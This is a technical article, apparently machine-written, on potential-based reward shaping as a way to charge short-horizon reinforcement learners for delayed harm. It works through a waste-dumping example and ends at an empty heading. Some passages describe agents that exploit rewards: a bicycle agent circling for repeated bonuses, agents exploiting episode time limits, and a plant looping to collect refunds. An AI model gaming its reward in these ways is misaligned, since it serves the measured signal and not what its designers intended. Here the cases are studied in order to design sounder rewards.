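# Potential-based reward shaping that charges a short-horizon learner for estimated future harm

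## How a short horizon hides later harm

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the learner or agent, to make a series of decisions by giving it a numerical reward after each one. Many learners add up rewards over only a short period. Such a learner can choose an action that causes harm after that period ends, and its training will not penalize the choice. One proposed remedy is to estimate the later harm and penalize the learner as soon as it enters a state from which the harm will follow. The penalty takes the form of potential-based reward shaping, a method from 1999 for adding to a reward, which researchers have mostly used to speed up learning.

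### The decision problem

The usual model of the learner's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. At each step the learner observes the state s, picks an action, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s'. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

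The agent's aim is a high return, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines as the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, keeps the sum finite when the process never ends and gives near rewards more weight than distant ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now counts for 10 × 0.9⁵, or 5.90. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent myopic.

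A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s when the agent follows a particular policy.

Harm needs two more quantities. The harm cost c is the harm that occurs on one transition, as a non-negative number. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), a preprint on delayed harm, uses a signal of this type: it is never negative, it arrives after a delay of D steps, and it depends on the states and actions during the delay. In an MDP a delay like that must leave a trace in the state. If waste is lying in the ground, the state has to record it. The harm value H(s) is then the value function with costs in place of rewards:

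H(s) = expected value of c_0 + γ c_1 + γ² c_2 + …, starting from s

Like V, the harm value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. For example, buried waste has a lower harm value if someone will dig it up.

### A plant with waste to get rid of

Suppose a plant in state s_0 must choose once between dumping its waste, for a reward of 5, and treating it, for a reward of 3. Nothing further happens after treatment. After dumping, the plant passes through states s_1, s_2 and so on as the waste seeps away, and the waste causes harm of 10 on the transition from s_5 to s_6. There are no other rewards or harms, and γ = 0.9.

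The harm comes five steps after the decision, so its discounted size is 5.90. Dumping is therefore worth 5 − 5.90 = −0.90, while treatment is worth 3, so an agent that counts the later harm treats the waste.

The window is the number of steps N over which the learner adds up rewards. With a window of three steps, the total covers the transitions from s_0 to s_3 and misses the harm, which occurs three transitions later. The learner dumps because dumping gives a total of 5 and the alternative gives 3. The total would include the harm only if the window were at least six steps long.

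*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) calls this length the "reward horizon". It is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead to identify the best first action from the rewards. For the plant, it is six steps.

### Three ways to cut a horizon

Truncation means leaving out anything the learner would otherwise count. The plant dumps its waste under each type of truncation below, but each type leaves the harm out of the calculation in a different way.

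A planner with a fixed look-ahead simulates k steps, adds up the rewards, carries out only the first action and then plans again from the new state. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a planner of this kind that treats every reward beyond step k as zero. It proves that in some deterministic environments the planner's loss is at least about (T − 1)/(k + 1) times the largest single-step reward, where T is the length of the episode. For a planner that looks three steps ahead in an episode of 101 steps, this lower bound is about 25 times the largest single-step reward.

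Replanning at every step does not help the plant. A three-step planner counts the harm once it reaches s_3, but by then no available action can prevent that harm. Wang and colleagues observed a similar pattern in experiments where a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions by moving step by step through a graph of facts. The researchers constructed "myopic traps", moves with a high immediate score that lead into a bad region. Methods that scored one move at a time often took the trap at the first decision. When the researchers forced a correct first move, all the methods did equally well, and when they forced the trap, all of them failed. The trouble therefore lay in the first choice, although these tests measured correct answers rather than harm.

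**A time limit on training episodes.** The trainer stops each episode after a fixed number of steps and starts a new one. With a planner, the plant still reaches s_6 and the harm occurs, but training episodes of three steps end before the harm can happen, so the learner's data contain no record of it.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. The limit may be part of the task, so that nothing after it matters, or the trainer may use it only to give the learner more varied experience of a task that continues past it. The paper's "Last Moment" problem shows how a time limit can hide a later penalty. An agent in state A can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave state B, and every further step there brings a penalty of 1. An agent that knows how much time is left learns to wait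 and jump on the final step, because the episode ends before any penalty arrives. A simulated one-legged robot behaved similarly in episodes of 300 steps. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, in a "photo finish" that would have ended in a fall had the simulation continued. This behaviour is correct if the task ends there, but it is a bad policy if the robot is supposed to keep going.

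Later software builds in this distinction. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for training environments, separates termination, after which there are no more rewards, from truncation, which refers only to stopping at an arbitrary time limit. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast reinforcement learning routines, sets the value of what follows to zero after a termination and to a supplied estimate after a truncation. For the plant, such an estimate helps only if it includes the harm.

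A designer can shorten a learner's horizon by lowering its discount factor, γ. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation horizon, which is part of the problem, from the planning horizon, which the designer may set lower. A discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten steps for 0.9 and a hundred for 0.99. Later harm still counts, but its weight shrinks with distance until it is too small to change the learner's choice. The plant's learner starts to prefer dumping when the discounted harm, 10γ⁵, falls below 2, the difference between the two rewards. This happens at a discount factor of about 0.72, or a horizon of between three and four steps.

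*MONA* (2025), which proposes training agents on the immediate reward only, points out that setting the discount factor γ to 0 is equivalent to using a horizon of one step.

Designers have several reasons to keep horizons short. Planning further ahead takes more computation. Jiang and colleagues also showed that when an agent has estimated its model of the world from limited data, a shorter planning horizon can produce a better policy, because the agent is less likely to overfit to accidents in the data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved for several learning methods that lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty term that limits overfitting. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, note that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, tends to become unstable when the effective horizon is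 long. In *MONA*, the short horizon is itself a safety measure, meant to stop agents from learning multi-step strategies that earn reward in unintended ways. A remedy that accounts for later harm without lengthening the horizon would keep these advantages.

### Harm outside the window and harm in no reward

So far, the plant's reward has included the harm of 10 as a deduction that came too late for the learner to count. But the reward may instead be only the plant's revenue minus its treatment costs, while people downstream bear the harm. The harm is then never deducted, so even a learner with an unlimited window and γ = 0.9 compares 5 with 3 and dumps.

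The two situations produce the same behaviour but need different repairs. A longer window fixes the case where the reward already includes a deduction for the harm but applies it too late. When no reward records the harm, somebody first has to measure it and add a deduction. A three-step learner would still miss that deduction, because it falls at the sixth step.

Murphy's example of an omission is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because it is rewarded for paperclips without any constraints. It could do this even with an arbitrarily long horizon.

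Writing about AI assistants tends to raise the two problems, delay and lack of measurement, together. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and their users' well-being, describes well-being as delayed and hard to observe at scale. Training therefore relies on substitutes available at every turn, such as engagement or helpfulness, and does not model well-being itself. The paper treats this as a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action led to a later result. But credit assignment addresses only the delay, which would remain even if developers could measure well-being perfectly and reward it. It can't help with effects that nobody measures, even immediate ones. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) likewise criticises current training methods for leaving out delayed and cumulative consequences. It adds that training for the long term must make explicit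 whose welfare counts, over what horizon and according to which values. Anyone who sets a harm cost for the plant has to answer the same questions, since the figure of 10 depends on whose loss is counted and who values it.

### The proposed charge

The proposal deals with both problems in one formula:

shaped reward = r − c + H(s) − γH(s')

The term r is the original reward. The term −c corrects the omission of harm by subtracting it on the step where it happens. (If r already subtracts this harm, −c should be left out.) The remaining terms change when the learner is penalized. On each move, −γH(s') subtracts the harm expected from the state the learner enters, and H(s) adds back the harm already expected from the state it leaves. The learner is therefore penalized for an increase in expected harm when it causes the increase.

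This is called potential-based shaping. It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where the potential Φ(s) is a number assigned to each state s. Here, Φ(s) = −H(s).

In the plant example, the harm value H is 0 in s_0 if it is computed for a policy that treats the waste. After dumping, H is 6.56 in s_1 and rises as the harm draws nearer, to 8.10 in s_3 and 10 in s_5.

| Transition | r − c | H(s) − γH(s') | Shaped reward |
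|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the waste | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dump: s_0 to s_1 | 5 | −5.90 | −0.90 |
| Each step from s_1 to s_5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s_5 to s_6 | −10 | +10 | 0 |

The learner now receives the whole charge when it dumps the waste. Even with a window of one step, it compares −0.90 for dumping with 3 for treating, so it treats the waste. This shortens what Laud and DeJong call the reward horizon from six steps to one, and they describe shaping in general as a way to reduce that horizon. If H assumed a policy that dumps, H(s_0) would be 5.90 instead of 0, but both options would gain 5.90 and the learner would still treat the waste.

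The last row of the table shows why the reward must include −c. When the harm occurs, the expected harm drops from 10 to 0, so the shaping terms add 10 to the reward, and −c, the penalty for the actual harm, cancels it. Without −c, a learner with a long enough window would recover the whole earlier deduction at that point and go back to dumping.

The shaping terms don't change which policy is best for an agent that counts the entire future. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this for potentials in general. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the result with the condition that matters for short windows, which is that whatever remains of the potential at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. In a three-step window it does depend on them. The sum of the shaping terms leaves a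 boundary term, γ^N Φ(s_N), which for the plant is −0.9³ × 8.10 = −5.90 after dumping and 0 after treatment. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) treats this remainder as an unfortunate consequence of finite horizons, because it can change which policy is optimal. Here that change is intended, because the remainder brings the later harm into the short total, much as a planner might score the last state it reaches by the harm still to come.

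Tessler and Mannor's method has a similar aim. It trains a substitute reward so that an agent planning over a short horizon does well on the original long task, and it improved long-run returns in simulated control tasks. Their substitute covers the whole reward, while the formula above leaves r unchanged and changes only when the harm is charged. No published study appears to have tested that formula as a whole on a short-horizon learner. The figures in the table are calculated from the definitions and assume that H is known exactly. In most real problems, H would have to come from a harm critic, which is a function, usually a neural network, trained to estimate the harm value. If the critic were trained only on three-step episodes of the plant, its training data would never include the harm it is supposed to predict.

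## The 1999 invariance theorem applied to a harm estimate

Even if the harm critic gave H(s) exactly for every state, the learner might still dump the waste. Its choice depends on how far ahead it counts reward and on whether its reward subtracts the harm when the harm occurs. Both conditions follow from the theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which shows that potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal. Researchers usually cite this result as reassurance that shaping cannot corrupt a task, but it also means that shaping cannot make up for a task reward that leaves out the harm.

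### Rewards for going in circles

The theorem explains a failure that designers had already met when they added bonuses by hand. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned the bonus again on each lap.

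Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give the example of a rider who moves along a row of positions, receiving −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. A designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. One move forward and one back now earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, a rider who goes back and forth forever collects more than one who finishes. The slides then assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the positions and add the change in potential to the reward instead. A forward move still adds 3, but a backward move now subtracts 3, so the pair earns −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

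A designer can easily make the same mistake with harm. Suppose the plant can dig up freshly dumped waste and return from s_1 to s_0, and the designer pays it for every fall in expected harm without charging it for any rise. The plant then earns H(s_1), or 6.56, each time it digs up the waste. It can repeat this forever, and unless digging is expensive, the loop makes a profit even if dumping brings in no revenue. Under potential-based shaping, the plant loses 5.90 when it dumps the waste and gains 6.56 when it digs it up one step later. Discounted by 0.9, that gain is also worth 5.90, so the two shaping terms cancel.

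### What the theorem proves

The theorem covers MDPs with finitely many states and actions, in which the learner maximises expected return over the whole future. The discount factor γ must be below 1, or may equal 1 if every policy eventually reaches an end state that the learner cannot leave and where it earns nothing more. The potential Φ can be any function of the state. Under these conditions, adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward does not change the set of optimal policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier version, from 1975.

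The proof takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the action value, which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation relates each action value to the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r + γ max Q(s', a')

The maximum is over the actions a' available in the next state. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and on the right add γΦ(s') and take it away again:

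Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ max [Q(s', a') − Φ(s')]

The first bracket is the shaped reward. The equation is therefore the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q − Φ in the place of Q. The optimal action values in the shaped problem must then be

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping shifts the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. According to Klassen's slides, the identity holds for any fixed policy as well as the optimal one. Shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too.

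The proof does not require Φ to be a good guide. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained a potential for simulated robot tasks on a vision-language model's judgements about which of two images showed more progress towards a goal. In a door-opening experiment, they replaced the model with a source of labels whose error rate they could set. Runs with mostly wrong labels tended to start out behind runs without shaping. When every label was wrong, the potential drew the robot arm away from the goal, yet the agent still learned to optimise the true reward and eventually did better than the unshaped runs. They suggest that the misleading potential may have made exploration more efficient. A rival method that added the learned judgements directly to the reward settled on inferior policies in some tasks.

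That robustness to wrong potentials is a drawback for anyone who wants the potential to have a lasting effect, because even a perfect potential does a full-horizon learner no permanent good. With Φ = −H, the theorem gives Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) + H(s). When the plant's reward omits the harm, its action values in s_0 are 5 for dumping and 3 for treatment. The shaping adds H(s_0), which is 0 for a policy of treating the waste, to both values, so the learner still dumps even though its potential contains an exact forecast of the damage.

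### Other bonuses

The 1999 paper includes a converse that limits a designer's search for safe bonuses that are not potential-based. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates it: if no potential generates a given bonus, then there are transition probabilities and rewards for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. This means that no other form of bonus is safe in every possible environment. It does not mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based, though *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that people sometimes read it that way.

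Designers usually know something about their environment, such as that an agent on a grid cannot jump between distant squares. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) asked whether such knowledge makes other bonuses safe. They drew the possible transitions as a graph and treated potential-based shaping as the gradient of Φ on that graph, by analogy with a conservative force in physics, where the energy a journey needs depends only on where it starts and ends. They proved that, for endless discounted tasks, bonuses from bounded potentials are still the only additive ones that preserve the optimal policies under every reward function. The proof requires that, wherever the graph forks, separate actions can lead to the separate branches. The plant meets this condition because its only fork is the choice between dumping and treatment.

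If the designer also knows the reward, more bonuses can be added without changing the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. For the plant, a flat penalty of 1 for dumping is one such change, because dumping would still earn 4, compared with 3 for not dumping.

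But if the reward omits the harm, the designer wants the optimal policy to change, so they have to add something other than a potential difference. The obvious choice is to subtract the harm cost c.

If the designer instead deducted γH(s') on every move and never added H(s) back, the plant would be penalized for the same harm on each of the five moves from s_0 to s_5. Each deduction is worth 5.90 when discounted to the time of the decision, so the plant would lose 29.52 for harm worth 5.90. Even if dumping earned a reward of 20, the plant would not dump, although 20 − 5.90 = 14.10 is more than the 3 it gets for treatment. The H(s) term in the shaping formula prevents this repeated penalty and also produces the refund described below.

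### A starting guess that experience overwrites

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which a learner may take a long time to find. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what shaping does in the meantime. He considered Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated action values. After each move it adjusts one entry by a fraction of the error

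r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

One such learner receives shaping rewards. A second receives none, but each entry in its table starts higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, both learners make the same adjustments throughout training. This is because both learners' errors contain γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The shaping reward adds this quantity to the first learner's error. It appears in the second learner's error because Φ(s') is already part of its estimate for the next state and Φ(s) is part of the estimate it is correcting.

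The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions from the differences between their values therefore works the same way with either table. This includes always taking the action with the highest value and the usual ways of adding random exploration.

Shaping with a harm potential is thus equivalent to starting an ordinary learner with a pessimistic estimate of −H(s) for every action in s. If the reward contains no harm, experience gradually removes the pessimism. Wiewiora's result lets us calculate how fast this happens for the plant. Assume that the learner replaces each old estimate completely with the new one, and that its reward leaves out c. The first time it dumps, it values the choice at 5 − 0.9 × 6.56 = −0.90, which is worse than treatment. It then follows the waste to s_5. The harm occurs there, but the reward deducts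 nothing for it, so the learner revises the value of s_5 from −10 to 0.

The next time the learner dumps, the correction reaches s_4, because the value of s_4 depends on that of s_5. The correction moves back one more state with each further episode. On the sixth dump, the learner estimates the value of dumping as 5, and from then on it prefers to dump.

A learner that never explored would stop dumping once it had tried both options, and it would never discover that the predicted losses don't occur. Wiewiora similarly notes that in tasks with a goal, an agent can take exponentially long to find the goal when initial values are too low. A harm potential may therefore keep a learner away from dangerous states for much of its training, but this protection wears off as the learner explores those states.

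Wiewiora's equivalence applies to learners that store values in tables, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against assuming it for neural networks. The equivalence also requires a fixed potential, but the potential changes if the harm critic keeps improving during training. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) notes that no choice of initial values can reproduce the effect of a changing potential, but that policy invariance still holds, as Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012. Updating the critic therefore does not make the learner's concern for harm last.

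The 2025 paper mainly studies the effect of adding the same constant to Φ in every state. This ought to make no difference, since it leaves all preferences between states unchanged, but it does change the reward on each step. If the constant is b/(γ − 1), every reward rises by b, except on the move that ends an episode, where the potential must be zero.

Müller and Kudenko found that this shift could determine whether an agent learned anything within its training time. In a grid task with a reward of 1 at the goal, they tried three sets of initial action values. For each set, only the shift that matched the initial values led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. They also tested deep Q-networks, which replace the table of action values with a neural network. In Cart Pole, where the agent must keep a pole balanced on a cart, agents with a zero or negative b learned faster and reached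 better policies than agents without shaping. Agents with a positive b scored close to zero. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, agents solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and 1 gave the best policies.

A constant shift in the potential corresponds to a uniform error in the harm critic. If the critic overestimates the harm in every state by k, the shaping adds an extra (1 − γ)k to the learner's reward at each ordinary step. With γ = 0.99 and an overestimate of 100, the learner gets a bonus of 1 per step. A shift in this direction ruined learning in Cart Pole and helped in Mountain Car. These experiments tested learning speed in tasks without any harm, so we can't use them to predict the effect on a harm-averse agent. But they do show that a designer can't ignore an error in the critic just because the theorem makes it irrelevant in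 the long run.

### The refund

The pessimism disappears because the shaping terms eventually add back what they subtracted. The derivation below combines the 1999 theorem with the definition of the harm value. No published work appears to give this derivation for harm.

The plant's learner receives a penalty of 5.90 when it dumps the waste. While the waste seeps, H rises by a factor of 1/γ on each step, so H(s) equals γH(s') and the shaping term is zero. When the harm occurs, H falls to zero and the shaping term adds 10 to the learner's reward. This happens five steps after the decision, so its discounted value is 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90, which exactly cancels the initial penalty.

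The general case follows from the definition of H. For a learner that follows the policy on which H is based,

H(s) = expected value of c + γH(s')

so the shaping term H(s) − γH(s') equals, on average, the harm cost c of that step. If the reward does not subtract c, the learner is left with this as income. After paying on entry, it earns an amount equal to the harm at the moment the harm happens.

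The penalty can also be returned gradually. For example, a leak that causes harm of 1 on every step for ever has a harm value of 10 when γ = 0.9. A learner that enters this state from a safe one receives a penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then receives a reward of 10 − 9 = 1 on every step it stays there, and the discounted sum of those rewards is 9. A designer who looked only at the individual rewards would see the learner repeatedly rewarded in a state that does constant harm.

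Müller and Kudenko describe a general form of this effect in which negative potentials, such as −H, can give a positive shaping reward for a move to a slightly worse state. At γ = 0.9, a move from an expected harm of 9 to one of 9.5 earns 9 − 8.55 = 0.45. For a full-horizon learner, the charge on entry offsets these rewards, so they do no harm of their own, but no net charge remains either. Over the whole future, the shaping terms add up to H(s_0) whatever the learner does, so their sum cannot influence any choice.

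Some researchers have built repayment into a method on purpose. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes two methods that Forbes and colleagues developed in 2024 for bonuses that encourage exploration. One sets the potential to minus the expected future bonus, which is the harm potential with bonuses in place of harm costs. The other subtracts all the bonuses it has added by the end of the episode. Both are meant to let exploration speed up learning without affecting the final policy. Repayment serves that aim well, but it defeats the purpose of a charge for harm, which should still affect the policy after training.

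### The penalty with harm in the reward

With c subtracted from the reward as well, the learner's total penalty on a move is

c + γH(s') − H(s)

The first two terms, the cost on this step and the discounted harm expected afterwards, add up to the harm that follows from the action. The last term is the harm already expected before the learner acted. The expected penalty is therefore how much the action raises expected harm, compared with following the policy on which H is based.

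If the learner does what that policy would have done, its expected penalty is zero, even while harm from an earlier mistake is still arriving. An action that reduces the expected harm earns a reward. In the leaking state described above, a penalty of 1 per step now cancels the learner's reward of 1 per step, so staying there earns nothing.

For ordinary rewards, Müller and Kudenko point out that when the potential is the optimal value function, the shaped reward is exactly zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. A learner can then identify the best action from the immediate reward alone. The harm potential does this only for the harm part of the return, so delayed benefits remain as hard for the learner to detect as before.

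Using expected harm matters when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a liner under the waste has an even chance of holding, and nobody finds out until the transition from s_5 to s_6. All the harm values halve, so the learner loses 2.95 when it dumps. On the last transition, it loses a further 10 − 5 = 5 if the liner fails and gains 5 if the liner holds, which averages to zero. The plant is therefore penalized for the risk when it dumps, and the later outcome adds noise to the rewards without changing their mean. Dumping is now worth 5 − 2.95 = 2.05, still less than the 3 for treatment.

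Only the −c term gives a full-horizon learner a lasting reason to avoid harm. The shaping just moves the penalty to an earlier step. That may speed up learning, but with c in its reward, the learner would treat the waste without any shaping.

### Windows of three and eight steps

With a finite window, the shaping terms add up to H(s_0) plus the boundary term, −γ^N H(s_N). Whether the learner recovers the earlier penalty depends on whether the harm occurs before the window closes.

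The table gives the value of dumping from s_0 for the four possible rewards, with windows of three and eight steps. Treatment is worth 3 in every case. The figures are calculated from the definitions with an exact H, not measured in an experiment.

| Reward | Dumping, 3-step window | Dumping, 8-step window |
|---|---|---|
| r | 5 | 5 |
| r − c | 5 | −0.90 |
| r + H(s) − γH(s') | −0.90 | 5 |
| r − c + H(s) − γH(s') | −0.90 | −0.90 |

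In the third row, the reward has shaping but no c. The three-step learner is charged 5.90 on entry, and its window closes at s_3, before any refund. Dumping is worth −0.90 to it and treating is worth 3, so it treats the waste. The eight-step learner is charged the same 5.90 but also counts the refund on the sixth transition, which is worth 5.90 to it. Dumping is now worth 5 and treating is still worth 3, so the longer horizon leads it to the worse behavior of dumping the waste.

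The learner switches from treating the waste to dumping it when its window grows from five steps to six. A designer who tested the plant's learner with a short window would see it avoid harm and might conclude that the reward was sound. The same learner, later given a window of six steps, would start dumping without any change to the reward or any error in the critic. The learner treats the waste at both window lengths only with the reward in the fourth row.

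A missing c can also cause problems when the window stays at three steps. Suppose a plant inherits waste that someone else dumped, and can dig it up at a cost of 2. H is calculated on the assumption that the waste will otherwise stay in place. At s_1 or s_2, the harm lies outside the window. The learner digs because digging lowers the expected harm and earns a refund larger than its cost, while waiting earns nothing.

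At s_3 the harm is the third transition ahead, just inside the window. If the learner digs up the waste, it receives a refund of 8.10 and loses 2 for digging, which leaves 6.10. If it waits, the harm occurs two steps later and the learner receives a refund of 10, worth 8.10 after discounting. The learner waits because the discounted refund is the same whether it prevents the harm or lets it happen, and waiting avoids the loss from digging.

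Subtracting c cancels the payment for waiting, which brings its total to 0. Digging still earns 6.10, so the learner removes the waste.

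## Planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead

A chess program cannot follow every line of play to checkmate, so it searches a few moves ahead, scores the positions where the search stops, and picks the move that leads towards the best score. Claude Shannon described this method in 1950. Computer scientists call the score a leaf evaluation, because the possible sequences of moves branch like a tree and the search stops at the leaves.

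A planner for the waste plant could likewise search three steps ahead and then subtract the estimated harm still to come after the last state it reaches. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect. Over any fixed number of steps, adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to every reward ranks plans exactly as adding a discounted Φ once, at the last state, does.

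### The sum over a window

Take a plan that leads from s_0 to s_N and earns the reward r_t on the step from s_t. Its shaped total is

Σ γ^t [r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)], for t = 0 to N − 1

Multiplying out the bracket gives three separate sums:

Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} γ^t r_t + Σ_{t=1}^{N} γ^t Φ(s_t) − Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} γ^t Φ(s_t)

The two sums of potentials contain the same terms from t = 1 to t = N − 1, with opposite signs. Those terms cancel, which leaves

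Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} γ^t r_t + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

With a window of three steps, for example, the shaping terms are

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + [γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2)] = γ³Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_0)

Every plan the planner compares starts in s_0, so −Φ(s_0) is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the choice. The boundary term γ^N Φ(s_N) can change which plan is chosen, because different plans can end in different states. By the same lemma, a designer who already has a leaf evaluation can instead use it as a potential and get the same ranking of plans.

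The proof covers the totals, not the method of search. Sorg and colleagues warn that some approximate planners might still be affected by the constant, although the three they studied are not.

### Why the boundary term matters in a short window

The 1999 theorem covers an infinite horizon, where the boundary term γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks towards zero as N grows if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a harm value of 10 changes the total by less than 0.001 at the end of a 100-step window, but by 7.29 at the end of a three-step window.

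*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* gives a window length that is always long enough for the best policy under the shaped reward to match the best policy over the whole future without shaping. Let the potential vary by at most Φ_max and let the rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The window is long enough when

γ^N [Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ)] < the gap in value between the best policy and the second best

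The left side is the most that the boundary term and the uncounted later rewards can contribute together. For a plant whose reward leaves out the harm, the gap between dumping and treating is 5 − 3 = 2. The potential varies by 10 and the largest reward is 5, so the bracket is 10 + 50 = 60, and the condition holds from 33 steps onwards. The plant actually goes back to dumping once it looks six steps ahead, when the refund enters its window. The bound is much higher because it must hold for any task with the same three numbers.

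A planner with a short look-ahead never gets near such a length, however long it operates. It uses the shaped rewards only to compare plans. Each time it replans, it discards the totals and starts a new window with a new last state and a new, undiminished boundary term.

Suppose a new batch of waste arrives at every step and the plant has to dump or treat each one. The harm value is now the sum of the harm from all the batches in the ground, assuming the plant treats later ones. At each decision, the earlier batches lower the totals for dumping and treating equally, and dumping the new batch lowers the total for dumping by a further 5.90. The full penalty therefore applies to each new batch the planner considers dumping, so it treats every batch for the same reason.

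### The plant with three windows

When the reward includes c and the harm value is exact, dumping a single batch totals −0.90 for any window length. The next table uses the lemma to show where the harm enters each total. The calculation is derived from the lemma, as Sorg and colleagues did not write about harm.

| Window | Reward for dumping | Harm inside the window | Harm charged at the last state | Total |
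|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 | 0 | −0.9 × 6.56 = −5.90 | −0.90 |
| 3 steps | 5 | 0 | −0.9³ × 8.10 = −5.90 | −0.90 |
| 8 steps | 5 | −5.90 | 0 | −0.90 |

Treatment is still worth 3, so all three planners treat the waste. The totals agree because a window only splits the harm between c, which covers the part before the window closes, and H(s_N), which covers the rest. An error in H(s_N) would also enter the total, multiplied by γ^N.

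The planner still counts benefits only within its three-step window. Suppose dumping also frees some land, which brings a reward of 10 on the transition from s_5 to s_6. That reward is worth 5.90 at the time of the decision and offsets the harm, so dumping is worth 5 and a full-horizon planner dumps. The three-step planner counts the harm but misses the later reward, so it treats the waste. A harm potential can thus make a short-horizon planner more cautious than a full-horizon one. Sorg and colleagues point out that the optimal value function V*, which covers the whole return, fully corrects for a short window if the planner computes its expectations exactly. The harm value covers only the harm part of such a function.

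Agreement between windows also depends on what the plant does after the window closes. Suppose the plant can dig up the waste for 2, but only on the step straight after dumping, and that H is calculated as if the waste stays where it is. A three-step planner values dumping and then digging at 5 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.20 and prefers this to treatment. A one-step planner uses H for everything after the first move, so it leaves out the option of digging, values dumping at −0.90 and treats the waste. Both planners have an exact harm value for the policy of leaving the waste in place, but the one-step planner would do better than that policy after dumping.

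### Harm that depends on the route

The potentials of intermediate states cancel when shaping rewards are added up along a route, which limits the preferences that shaping can express. Sorg and colleagues illustrate this in their Theorem 1 with two routes of equal length and no task reward. One leads from s_1 through s_2 to s_3, and the other from s_1 through s_4 to s_3. Both routes receive the same shaped total, γ²Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_1), whatever the potential. A general reward function can assign a different reward to each step and so favor one route over the other. Potential-based rewards are therefore a strict subset of the rewards a designer can use.

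The designer can still penalize harm that occurs along one of the routes, because the proposed formula includes a term, −c, that applies to individual transitions and is not potential-based. A spill on the way through s_4 lowers the total for that route even though both routes end in the same place.

Harm that is still to come is harder to handle. Suppose the plant's state description records only that the yard is empty and how many steps have passed since the decision. The yard is empty after either dumping or treatment, so both options lead to the same recorded state. A potential can give that state only one value, and a harm critic would learn some average of the two outcomes. Both options would then receive the same charge, which would cancel out, and the planner would compare 5 with 3 and choose to dump.

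Strictly, that description breaks the Markov condition. The direct fix is to record where the waste went in the state. The two routes then end in different states, and the harm value can differ between them. If the designer cannot extend the state, Theorem 1 suggests another fix, which is to penalize the act of dumping itself. For the plant, a penalty of 5.90 would be enough. The designer would then have to work out the right penalty for each harmful action, and would lose shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

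### Planners that estimate by sampling

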